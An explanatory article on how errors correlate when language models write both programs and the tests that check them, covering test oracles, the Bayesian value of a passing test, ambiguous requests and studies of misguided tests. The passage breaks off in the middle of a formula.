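# Circularity and correlated errors when language models write both code and tests

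## What a passing test shows about a program

Large language models can write programs and the tests that check whether those programs behave as they should. When the same model writes both, the check is partly circular. If the model misunderstands the task, it may write a faulty program and tests that the program passes. Such errors in the program and tests are correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

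The problem matters most for coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run programs and report when they consider a job finished. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents long series of requests drawn from real open-source projects. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. According to *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), passing tests are arguably becoming weaker evidence as models take over the testing, while practitioners rely on them more. We can work out how strong that evidence is with some vocabulary and a little probability.

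### Specifications, tests and oracles

A specification describes what a program should do. For a language model, it is usually a request of a few sentences that leaves things out. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) calls such a request a "lossy compression" of the intended procedure and the setting in which it must run. Whoever writes the program and whoever writes the tests must each fill the gaps.

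*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains testing with isLeapYear, a function, or small program, that takes a year as input and should return "true" if it is a leap year and "false" otherwise. The specification is the calendar rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400.

A test is an input together with the output expected for it. Here are two:

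- input 2024, expected output "true";
- input 1900, expected output "false".

Suppose a programmer forgot that most century years are not leap years and wrote a function that returns "true" for every year divisible by 4. The function passes the 2024 test but fails the 1900 test, where the correct result is "false", and the programmer learns of the fault. With only the 2024 test, nobody would have noticed it. Programmers collect tests into a test suite, and a program passes the suite only if it passes every test in it.

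A test that expects "false" for 1900 needs a source for that answer. This source is called the test oracle, and for leap years it is the calendar rule. Most programs have no such convenient rule, and working out the right answers by hand takes a lot of effort. This difficulty is known as the test oracle problem, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveyed the techniques that testers had developed to get around it.

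Language models also have difficulty working out the correct expected output for a test. In a small study for *Nexus* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write tests from task descriptions, then traced each incorrect test to its cause. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, 89% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output and 11% had an invalid input. The split was similar on the other task sets.

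Two tests can look identical and still deserve different degrees of trust, so Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by what one would cite to defend the verdict. This might be a written specification, the existing code, or only what the model absorbed in training. A test based on the existing code accepts whatever the code does now, including its faults. The authority can also be another program, in which case the trust it deserves largely depends on who wrote it. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed implementation above agreement among several programs from the same model, which has the weakest claim to independence. They present this ordering as a conceptual argument, not a measured result.

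Researchers who study generated tests judge programs and tests against a reference solution, a program accepted as correct. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) labels this correctness a working assumption. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) take their reference solutions from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects, each paired with the repaired version. Their study counts any program whose output differs from the repaired version's as faulty, even where the specification could reasonably be read to allow the difference. Outside research there is normally no reference solution, since a person who had one would not need the new program.

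### Four outcomes of a single test

A test run on both a faulty program and a correct one has four possible outcomes, a classification used by Zhao and colleagues. The leap-year examples below use the faulty function that ignores centuries.

| Outcome | Faulty program | Correct program | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | pass | pass | 2024, expect "true" |
| Effective test | fail | pass | 1900, expect "false" |
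| Misguided test | pass | fail | 1900, expect "true" |
| Fails both | fail | fail | 2023, expect "true" |

The misguided test is the one we would expect from circularity. Its writer chose a good input, the year on which the faulty function goes wrong, but made the same mistake about centuries as the programmer. *On the risk of coding before testing* distinguishes between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault when its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. To detect the fault, the test must also have the correct expected output. The misguided test triggers the fault but passes because its expected output is wrong in the same way as the program's.

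A faulty program usually does most things correctly, so most correct tests will pass on it. Zhao and colleagues had models write tests for 318 faulty Java methods while showing them the faulty code. Of the tests that passed on the faulty version, about 94% on average also passed on the repaired version. These tests correctly checked behaviour that the fault did not affect. An earlier study had counted every test that passed on faulty code as misguided, which greatly overstates how many there are.

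A test suite accepts a faulty program when the program passes every test, which happens when each test is either misguided or passed by both the faulty and the correct program. The probability of this is the suite's miss rate. A suite rejects a correct program when even one test has the wrong expected result, and the probability of this is its false-alarm rate. A misguided test therefore fails to catch the fault and would also reject the repaired program.

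### How far a pass should raise belief

Let p be the probability that a program is correct before anyone runs a test on it (the prior), M the miss rate of the suite, and F its false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that the program is correct once it has passed:

P(correct | pass) = p(1 − F) / (p(1 − F) + (1 − p)M)

The numerator is the share of all programs that are correct and pass. The denominator adds the programs that are faulty and pass anyway.

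Suppose 700 of 1,000 programs are correct, a prior of 0.7, and the tests have a false-alarm rate of 0.1, so 630 of the correct programs pass. If the miss rate is 0.2, 60 of the 300 faulty programs also pass, and the probability that a passing program is correct is 630/690, or 0.91. If the miss rate is 0.6, 180 faulty programs pass and the probability drops to 630/810, or 0.78. A pass looks the same in both cases, but it removes most of the doubt at the lower miss rate and only raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.78 at the higher one.

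Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by (1 − F)/M, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. This ratio is 4.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. When M equals 1 − F, the ratio is 1 and faulty programs pass as often as correct ones, so a pass is no evidence of correctness. Real test suites can come close to this. Cuadron and Gupta report that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance that finished work was wrong.

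A failed test is also ambiguous. With a miss rate of 0.6 and the other figures unchanged, a program that fails its suite is still correct with probability 0.37. An agent that changes the program after every failure will sometimes break a correct program.

A prior of 0.7 is realistic for some kinds of work. The ten agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested completed between 66% and 84% of the requests in a series of twenty, where each request built on the code the agent had already written. At a miss rate of 0.6, a passing test would raise those probabilities to 0.74 and 0.89. The agents completed 95% of requests on average when given each one in isolation, so the prior depends heavily on the state of the existing code.

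In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both error rates for pre-release checks on programs that needed repair after an update to the software they ran on. A check using only typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, which the researchers wrote from the update's release note to test the changed behaviour, cut this to 6.5%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%. With a prior of 0.7 that a repair is correct, a pass would raise that probability to 0.85 with the first check and 0.97 with the second. These two probabilities are illustrative, because the miss rates cover a set of possible repairs without weighting them by how often a model would choose each one. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old software, not from a model, so the extra input's benefit was measured with a trustworthy oracle.

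### Why more tests from the same source stop helping

Writing more tests can make up for a high miss rate if the tests miss faults independently of one another. If each test misses a given fault with probability m, then k independent tests all miss it with probability m^k. With m = 0.8, ten tests would together miss about 11% of faults, and twenty would miss about 1%.

Now suppose that a share s of faults is mirrored in the tests, meaning that the mistake behind the fault also shaped every test that might have exposed it. No test from that source catches a mirrored fault. Each test misses any other fault with probability m, as before. The miss rate of k tests is then

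M = s + (1 − s)m^k

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. With s = 0.3 and m = 0.8, ten tests miss 0.375 of faults, and adding more tests cannot reduce this below 0.3. The table compares these results with those for fully independent misses and shows the belief that a pass would justify, again with a prior of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

| Tests | Miss rate, independent | Miss rate, 30% mirrored | Belief after a pass, independent | Belief after a pass, 30% mirrored |
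|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.860 | 0.724 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.529 | 0.865 | 0.799 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.375 | 0.951 | 0.848 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.308 | 0.995 | 0.872 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.875 |

The two cases give similar results with one test but very different results with twenty. After twenty passes, a developer who assumes independence will be nearly certain that the program is correct, even though about one in eight passing programs is still faulty. The table is also optimistic because it holds the false-alarm rate fixed as tests are added. If each test had a separate 2% chance of rejecting a correct program, a suite of fifty would reject it 64% of the time.

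The formula simplifies by treating a fault as either fully mirrored or not mirrored at all. It also assumes that tests miss the remaining faults independently, which they do not, because models write repetitive tests. For *MIST-RL* (2026), researchers had a model write 20 tests per task and scored them by mutation, which means planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. The first five tests typically achieved over 85% of the full suite's score. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) likewise reports only a weak relation between the size of a generated suite and the share of real faults it detects.

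Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a similar ceiling in a different way in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*. They treat n correlated tests as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between one test catching a fault and another catching it. If r is 0.2, that number stays below five however many tests are added. If each test catches a fault one time in five, the chance that every test misses it then levels off at about 0.33. They acknowledge that the derivation is approximate, but detection did level off below 100% in their experiments on programming contest problems.

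In their experiment, the inputs were random and a correct solution supplied the expected outputs, so no misreading of the task could have entered the tests. Detection still reached a plateau because the inputs kept testing the same places. A plateau therefore shows that tests overlap, not that the test writer shared the programmer's mistake.

### Degrees of independence

Tests can be useful even if they are only partly independent of the program they check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes what two participants in software work may share, including training data, the underlying model, tools and the basis on which they judge correctness, and calls this sharing "graded, not binary". For example, models from two companies may have learned from much the same public code. On this account, independence depends on which two participants are compared, so a set of tests may be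 a good check on one model's programs and a poor check on another's.

Ghanem proposes measuring this correlation as the rate at which tests miss faults introduced by the program's own author, divided by the rate at which they miss faults from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates correlated failure (the underlying quantity is a covariance between faults and misses). In the worked example above, if none of the outside faults were mirrored, the ratio would be about 1.1 for a single test and 3.5 for ten. An experiment that examines tests one at a time could therefore easily overlook a correlation that dominates the performance of a large suite.

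Research on model-written tests therefore has to establish whether the faults in a program coincide with the gaps in its tests, since they don't always. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the model's tests never checked that certain request keys belonged to the right user. When a fault was planted at that point, all of the model's tests still passed, and a separate verifier caught it. But the model's own program had handled the keys correctly every time. The researchers caution that a strong model and precise specifications may have prevented misreadings shared by the code and the tests.

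When tests miss a program's faults, the cause may be misconceptions that the shared author brought to both the code and the tests, or it may be the difficulty of the task. A problem that misleads the programmer may mislead any test writer, related or not. Ma and colleagues found that models' solutions easily passed the same models' tests, and took this as a sign of blind spots, but tests that were too easy would produce the same result.

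When code and its tests share an error, the best remedy depends on whether the cause is shared authorship or the difficulty of the task. If the cause is shared authorship, having a different model write the tests should help, even if that model is no more capable. If the cause is difficulty, switching models does little by itself, and the tests need a more skilled writer or outside information, such as a worked example from the person who requested the program. A post hoc comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests that skill matters more. The strongest model's tests screened repairs best, and tests from the model that wrote the repair did no worse than tests from other models. The comparison covered 21 tasks and four model families.

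## How one misreading of the request enters both program and tests

A test writer can't copy mistakes from code it hasn't seen, but wording in the request that misleads the programmer can mislead the test writer too. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) describes a method in which one agent writes a program and another writes tests from the specification alone, on the assumption that this separation makes the tests objective. Both agents still read the same request, however, so they can misinterpret it in the same way.

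### Two readings of "the same characters"

HumanEval includes a task to "check if two words have the same characters". The intended program compares sets of letters and ignores how often each letter occurs. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model-written program that checked for anagrams instead, returning "true" only if every letter occurred equally often in both words.

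The words "aab" and "abb" separate the two readings. Both words consist of the letters a and b, so the intended answer is "true". But "aab" has two a's and "abb" has one, so the program that counts letters returns "false". Here are three tests that a model might write for this task:

| Test | Program that counts letters (faulty) | Program that compares sets (correct) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
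| ("abc", "cab"), expect "true" | pass | pass | Passes both |
| ("aab", "abb"), expect "false" | pass | fail | Misguided test |
| ("aab", "abb"), expect "true" | fail | pass | Effective test |

The readings give different answers only when two words contain the same letters but in different numbers. A test writer who picks ordinary short words may never try such a pair. A careful writer who believes that letter counts matter has good reason to try ("aab", "abb") to check that the program counts correctly, and will expect "false".

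Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, turn this idea into a definition. A request R is ambiguous for programming purposes if it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, and at least one input x for which they require different outputs:

F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x)

F_I(x) is the output that interpretation I of the request requires for input x. An input x is revealing if two interpretations, I and J, require different outputs for it, so that F_I(x) ≠ F_J(x). If there is no revealing input, the two interpretations describe the same program and the ambiguity is harmless.

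### Four routes to a shared misreading

The "same characters" task shows the simplest route, an ambiguous phrase. Yang and colleagues sort such phrases by the source of the ambiguity. It can be a single word, such as "pattern", which can mean a literal piece of text or a formula for matching many texts, or the grammar, as when "it" could refer to either of two lists. It can also be a whole expression. Removing "duplicate occurrences" from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 could leave 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or only 1, 3, 5. Function names can mislead too. Chen, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept one copy of each repeated element when the task was to remove every copy, because the function was called remove_duplicates. A clearer name fixed the program. A test writer normally sees the same name, because the tests have to call the function.

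A misreading can also enter through a case that the request leaves out. One HumanEval task asks for a function that converts a number to a different base, such as binary. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* that GPT-3.5's program returned empty text for the number 0, where the correct answer is "0". The program passed every HumanEval test because none of them tried 0. Among 557 incorrect programs from six models, they found 19 that had passed all the tests. People wrote the HumanEval tasks, so people can overlook such cases too.

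When a request leaves a detail open, a programmer and a test writer may also choose the same convention. Asked for a standard deviation, a model in the study by Chen, Yu and colleagues divided by the number of values, while the reference solution divided by one less. Both formulas are standard, and a test writer who favours the model's choice will calculate an expected output that matches the program's. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, observed a convention of this kind in three test suites generated separately for a function that names spreadsheet columns. All three required an error for column 0, but the reference solution returned empty text. Common training data is a likely explanation for such agreement, although the experiment did not trace its cause.

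The last route, a mistake about how a software library works, escapes testing only in some cases. Chen, Yu and colleagues describe a Python program that had to count sentences beginning with "I". The model wrote it as if Python's split function accepted regular expressions, as Java's does, so the program failed to divide the text into sentences. A simple test would catch this, because its expected output comes from counting the sentences and the program runs with the real split function. The mistake can survive if the test calculates its expected output with the same library call, or replaces the library with a stand-in that repeats the mistake.

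### Do the errors coincide in separate work?

These routes show how the program and tests could share a misreading, but not how often they do. The best recent evidence comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 software projects based on paid freelance jobs. Each model first questioned a simulated client about an incomplete request. The researchers then froze the conversation and started two isolated runs from it. In one, the model wrote the software, and in the other, it answered questions about what the software should do, which is close to what a test writer does when choosing an expected output.

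Errors in the two runs tended to fall on the same requirements. Across nine models, the software failed the tests for 9% to 14% of the requirements that the model had explained correctly, and for 32% to 66% of those it had explained incorrectly or not at all. Neither run had access to the other's output, so the errors did not spread from the code to the answers. Difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since a complicated requirement is harder both to explain and to program. The software also often met requirements that the model had explained incorrectly, so the overlap was far from complete.

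### Untried inputs and wrong expected outputs

If a program and its tests are based on the same misreading of the request, the tests can miss the resulting error in two ways. They may never try an input that would expose it, or they may try one but expect the wrong output. Extra coverage can fix only the first problem.

Haeri and Ghelichi measured both. Models wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out some of the rules, such as what to do with invalid input. On the eight main tasks, two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the programs, and Sonnet 4.6 also wrote all the tests, without seeing the code. Of the 48 programs, 30 were faulty, and the number caught depended on the test writer's instructions:

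| What the test writer received | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with instructions to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, with instructions to try invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The request, with instructions to check general properties on random inputs | 28 |
| The request and the full rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
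| The request and the full rules, as a list with one test per rule | 30 |

The tests written from the request alone had no wrong expected outputs. They missed errors only because they left some inputs untried, including all invalid ones. This explains why doubling the number of tests barely helped, while random inputs caught nearly everything without any extra information about the task.

If a writer has guessed the rules wrongly, writing more tests will only repeat the guess. Random inputs do not avoid this, because something still has to decide whether the output is right. Two of the 15 sets of random checks rejected the reference solution because they required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII", which the rules allowed. In another experiment, models rewrote functions from Python's standard library, with the library's own behaviour as the reference. Tests written from the request alone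 rejected correct programs 68% of the time, while tests written from the full rules never did.

A wrong expected output hides a fault only when the program contains the same mistake, as in the "same characters" task. If the program is wrong in some other way, the test fails but misdirects the repair. On a task that formats lengths of time, tests written from the request expected "1h 0m 0s", but the full rules required "1h". None of the programs repaired with these tests ended up correct.

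A test writer who had the full rules knew things that the programmer, who never saw them, did not. The advantage of having the rules therefore shows the value of outside information, not of separate authorship. The experiment also used 26 small tasks, most of them designed to leave something out. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models made no mistakes in 45 programs, so there were no errors for better tests to catch.

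*Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (Alves, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) had three models write tests for HumanEval. Wrong expected outputs were the most common error, as in the *Nexus* study. Neither study counted how many of these wrong outputs would match a mistake in a model's own program.

### How much of the trouble comes from the request

Chen, Yu and colleagues attribute 56% of the mistakes in their study to misleading wording, 21% to poor or insufficient worked examples, and only 6% to wrong knowledge of a programming language or its libraries. They gave 2,268 programming questions to GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from Alibaba, and examined only programs that compiled but then crashed or failed a test, so these percentages are not shares of all programs.

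To check each diagnosis, the researchers reworded the request and counted the diagnosis as confirmed if the new program passed every test. This is weaker proof than it sounds, because changing "the same characters" to "the same set of unique characters" removes an ambiguity but also supplies information the original lacked. The models date from 2024 and newer ones have surpassed them, so the 56% is best treated as a historical figure.

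Yang and colleagues instead made clear requests ambiguous, rewriting 1,304 programming tasks, mostly with a language model, so that each had an additional plausible reading. The share of correct programs fell by 7 percentage points on average across six models. GPT-4 accounts for much of the drop. On one group of tasks, it lost about 29 points for every kind of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. The uniformity of GPT-4's loss suggests that something besides misreading may have contributed.

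Requests for larger pieces of work still leave things out, even when experts prepare them. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for coding agents, found underspecified requests in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors had written and reviewed the requests themselves. A task counted as underspecified if its request omitted a requirement that most otherwise successful models skipped. One request introduced a flag to show whether a log display was following its newest entries, but did not say what the flag's value should be before the log had any entries. Every model that had passed the task skipped that requirement.

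### Would another reader make the same mistake?

These errors are partly the fault of the request rather than the model. If a request really has two readings, a program that follows either one is reasonable, and only the person who made the request can say which they meant. Human programmers misread requests too.

But a separate test writer is less useful if they would misread the request in the same way. Two people with different experience may read a request differently, and a failing test will then expose the disagreement. A model that writes both the program and the tests brings the same tendencies to both. None of these studies compares pairs of people with pairs of models, so the size of this human advantage is unknown.

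Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs per request and counted how often two of those programs gave different results on the same tests. For GPT-4 on the HumanEval tasks, ambiguity raised this rate from 14% to 28%. Separate attempts by one model therefore do sometimes follow different readings, but 72% of the pairs written for ambiguous requests still gave the same results, whether right or wrong. When the researchers pooled programs from five models, the rate rose only from 31% to 36%, because the models already disagreed often on clear requests, probably since some were much weaker than others.

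A second model may therefore misread the request in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that StarCoder, an openly available model released in 2023, also checked for anagrams in the "same characters" task. But they also report that the causes of errors varied considerably between models, even on the same task, so a second model might read the request differently.

### Asking before writing

A model that notices a missing detail in a request can ask about it instead of guessing. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 419 contest problems, each with one to three necessary details deleted. At each step, a model could ask one question or submit its program. Resolving every missing detail took an average of 1.6 questions per problem, but GPT-5 asked 0.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. Every model's solve rate was 8 to 20 percentage points lower than with the complete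 text.

Three of the models always asked about missing numerical precision, but no model asked more than one time in eight about missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. Extended reasoning did not make Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask more often. It slightly improved the model's results on complete problems and worsened them on incomplete ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps after a model has settled on an interpretation. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the study did not let them use tools or run programs.

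When Yang and colleagues asked models directly whether a request was ambiguous, the models flagged clear requests about as often as ambiguous ones, so a warning carried little information.

ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, checks a request for ambiguity by generating several programs, and asks clarifying questions if they behave differently. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these questions raised GPT-4's score on a set of basic Python tasks from 71% to 81%. But the check has the same weakness as a model's own tests. If every program follows the same wrong reading, the programs behave alike and ClarifyGPT doesn't ask anything.

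Li and colleagues provide the most current figures, from models that had instructions to ask about critical details:

| Model | Projects completed without questions | With questions | With complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Only part of the large gain from asking reflects better understanding, because some of the missing information was how to start the software and what form its inputs and outputs should take, which no programmer could reliably guess. The remaining gap of 26 to 32 points shows that the models still failed to obtain or use some of the information they needed.

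Models can also misunderstand the client's answers. Across the nine models, 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed were still explained incorrectly afterwards. If a model writes its program and tests from the same conversation, a misunderstood answer can enter both. A worked example leaves less room for misunderstanding because it specifies both an input and its expected output. In the "same characters" task, if a client states that "aab" and "abb" should give "true", any program based on letter counts will fail that example.

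## What changes when the test writer sees the program

A model can misread a request without seeing any code, but when it writes tests, it often does see the code. People commonly ask a model for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it, and many testing tools include the program in the prompt. If the program doesn't do what was requested, the model may take the tests' expected outputs from the faulty code instead of the request.

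### How a fault becomes an expected output

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a fault from Commons Lang, an open-source Java library. Java has several kinds of object that hold text, including String and StringBuilder. The library's method StringUtils.equals should return "true" whenever two such objects contain the same characters, even if they are different kinds of object. The faulty version used String's own comparison, which returns "true" only if the other object is also a String, so it treated the String "abc" and a StringBuilder containing "abc" as different.

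A model given this code wrote a test that compares those two objects and expects "false". The input was well chosen, because the faulty and repaired versions handle it differently. But the expected output came from the fault, so the test was misguided. Human programmers had made the mistake, and the model copied it from their code. A program and its tests can therefore share an error even when they were written by different authors.

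A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) based on all the text before it, so any code in the prompt can influence the expected outputs in the tests it writes. Treating that code as evidence of what its author wanted is often reasonable, because most code is largely correct and requests leave things out. Regression tests are meant to record what a program does now, so that developers notice if a later change alters it. EvoSuite, an older tool that generates Java tests without a language model, records current behaviour by design.

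Language models might do better than EvoSuite at finding faults, because they can use names and comments to work out what the programmer intended. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested this on code from 24 Java projects with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3. The models' expected outputs mostly followed what the code did, but performance was up to 15.4% higher when the tests used developers' names instead of the ones EvoSuite generates. The researchers concluded that people should inspect every expected output a model suggests.

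### Adding faulty code to the request

A test writer who has the original request could in principle check the code against it. *On the risk of coding before testing* examines whether models do this. The researchers used three sets of Python tasks: HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more thorough tests), MBPP (basic problems), and BigCodeBench (harder tasks that often require external libraries). Models wrote ten programs for each task. The researchers discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests. From the remaining faulty programs for each task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

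Five models then wrote tests: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. They could revise a test that did not compile, but not one that compiled but failed on the program. A fault counted as detected only if at least one test was effective.

One comparison imitated an ordinary conversation with a coding assistant. The conversation contained the task description, then the faulty program presented as the model's own reply, and then a request for tests. The resulting tests detected about 14% of the faults. In a fresh conversation with only the task description, the model's tests detected 25%.

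The researchers also tried other ways of showing the code. The table gives the average loss for each across the five models, compared with tests written from the task description alone.

| What the test writer did | Loss in detection (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrote tests from the description and the code | 13.2 |
| Wrote tests from the code alone | 15.1 |
| Summarised the code before writing tests | 15.5 |
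| Reasoned step by step before writing tests | 14.4 |
| Drafted tests, then checked and corrected them | 13.4 |
| Wrote tests in the conversation that contained the program | 12.7 |

The figures for step-by-step reasoning and for the full conversation are averages of the five models' results. The paper's own summary gives slightly lower losses of 13.4 and 11.7 points. Every model did worse under each of these conditions.

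The first two rows show that the models made little use of the description once they had the code. Giving them the description along with the code improved detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. When the two conflicted, the models mostly followed the code, although a developer who supplies both might expect them to notice the conflict.

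Extra reasoning did not solve the problem either. In step-by-step (chain-of-thought) reasoning, the model worked out the expected behaviour and listed cases before writing any tests. In the self-checking method, it drafted tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. The model could see the faulty program throughout, so it could reason carefully about the program and still arrive at the faulty output. GPT-5-mini, which used its built-in reasoning, lost about as much in the full conversation as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did not.

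### Better inputs, worse expected outputs

In these results, neither the number of tests nor how much of the program they exercise explains why tests written with the code in view detect fewer faults. With the self-checking method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, yet detected fewer faults. Tests written from the description ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average for every model, which left little room to improve coverage.

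Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, but they often triggered the fewest. Seeing the code seems to have helped the models find inputs on which the program went wrong, and then to have led them to expect the wrong output. The researchers did not grade the expected outputs directly, but a test that triggers a fault without detecting it must contain a wrong expected output.

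Haeri and Ghelichi found the reverse for tests written from incomplete requests, which missed faults because they left some inputs untried. Hiding the code therefore removes one source of wrong expected outputs, but it also removes clues about which inputs to try.

A test writer could try to keep both advantages by looking at the code when choosing inputs but not when writing expected outputs. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), for example, researchers took inputs on which a faulty program and the correct one behaved differently, then asked a model to complete the tests from the task description without showing it the faulty program. They could identify such inputs only because they had a reference solution. A developer would have to choose inputs without knowing which ones reveal a fault.

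### What hiding the code leaves undetected

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, tests written without seeing the code missed 75% of the faults, and seeing the code lowered detection by another 11 percentage points. For these faults, the influence of the code was therefore the smaller part of the problem. The misses that occurred without the code could come from misreading the request, choosing inputs that don't expose the fault, or working out the expected output incorrectly, but the experiment did not separate these causes.

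The low detection rate also reflects how the researchers chose the faults. They kept the program that failed the fewest reference tests, which selected for faults that appear only on particular inputs. An older study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives an idea of how much this matters because it picked faulty programs at random. Like the newer study, it had models write tests with and without a faulty program in the prompt. It used 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, a collection of harder programming problems.

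Averaged over the three task sets, correct tests written from the description detected 69% of the faulty programs, and those written from the description and the faulty code detected 63%. These models were much weaker than the ones in the 2026 experiment, so their higher detection rates probably come from easier faults. The drop from seeing the code was also smaller, at 6 points. Neither the 25% nor the 13-point loss should therefore be used as a general figure for model-written tests. Both apply to faults that are hard to find, which are also the ones a quick check is most likely to miss.

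For such faults, a pass is only weak evidence that the program is correct, though it is stronger when the test writer hasn't seen the code. Suppose that a program is correct with probability 0.7, that tests never reject a correct program, and that a faulty program fails only when a test properly detects its fault. A pass then raises the probability that the program is correct to 0.76 if the test writer saw only the description, and to 0.73 if it also saw the code.

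On MBPP, tests written from a vague or incomplete task description alone detected more faults than tests written from the original description with the faulty code, even though the test writer had less to go on. The gain was 14.0 points when the description left out details and 11.6 points when it used vaguer words. Changing the description's syntax and formatting still left a gain of 10.6 points. For some models, an altered description even gave better results than the original.

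This supports hiding the code even when the request is imperfect, but only for short, familiar tasks. MBPP problems are basic and publicly available, so a model may be able to fill in missing details from the rest of the wording or from similar problems in its training data. The experiment did not cover requests such as one for a company's billing software, which might leave out rules that no outsider could guess.

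### Misguided tests for real faults

Zhao and colleagues had models write tests for each of their 318 Java methods from Defects4J, once from the faulty version and once from the repaired version. The prompt also contained parts of the surrounding class, but no separate request. They tested 11 models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 13 configurations.

| Code shown to the test writer | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
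|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Repaired version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The percentages are shares of all the tests the models wrote. Showing the models faulty code made misguided tests, which confirm the fault, about eight times as common, and effective tests, which expose it, about a third as common. When shown the faulty code, the models wrote at least one misguided test for an average of 62 of the 318 methods and at least one effective test for only 45.

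The repaired version is a useful comparison, but a tool could not match its result just by hiding the faulty code, because a model that sees the repaired version can read the correct behaviour directly from it. The drop from 8.51% to 2.98% therefore combines the harm from seeing the fault with the effect of not seeing the correct behaviour. The number of misguided tests measures the harm more directly, because the repaired code gives a model no reason to expect the faulty output.

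Few of the tests were misguided in either case. In earlier work, Huang and colleagues had used the share of tests that passed on a faulty program to measure how far the program misled the model. This share was 35% when the model had seen only the faulty code and 26% when it had seen only the correct code. Zhao and colleagues object that most tests that pass on faulty code are valid, as their own results showed.

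The difference between the two rates is better evidence than either rate alone, because valid tests can pass regardless of which version the model saw. But it does not show how many tests were misguided. Huang and colleagues' other measurements avoid this problem because they use the correct program, on which any test that fails is wrong. When the model had the task description and faulty code, 47% of its tests passed on the correct program, compared with 74% when it had the description and correct code.

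Misguided tests are more common when a tool prompts the model for tests that pass. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past changes to three large open-source Python projects, SciPy, pandas and Qiskit. They used only faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests were misguided and 2.4% to 4.8% were effective. The procedure favoured misguided tests, because the model revised its tests for up to six rounds to make them pass on the faulty code.

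The study also followed misguided tests through later changes to the projects, and 83% to 91% were still misguided after several changes. When someone fixes the fault and such a test fails, the developer must work out whether the fix broke something or the test was wrong from the start. An agent that trusts its tests might undo the fix.

### Checking the effect in token probabilities

Counts of misguided tests depend on which tests a model happens to write. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured how likely models found a given test when they had seen different versions of the code. For a test T made up of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, and a piece of code C, the score is

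S(T, C) = (1/|T|) Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

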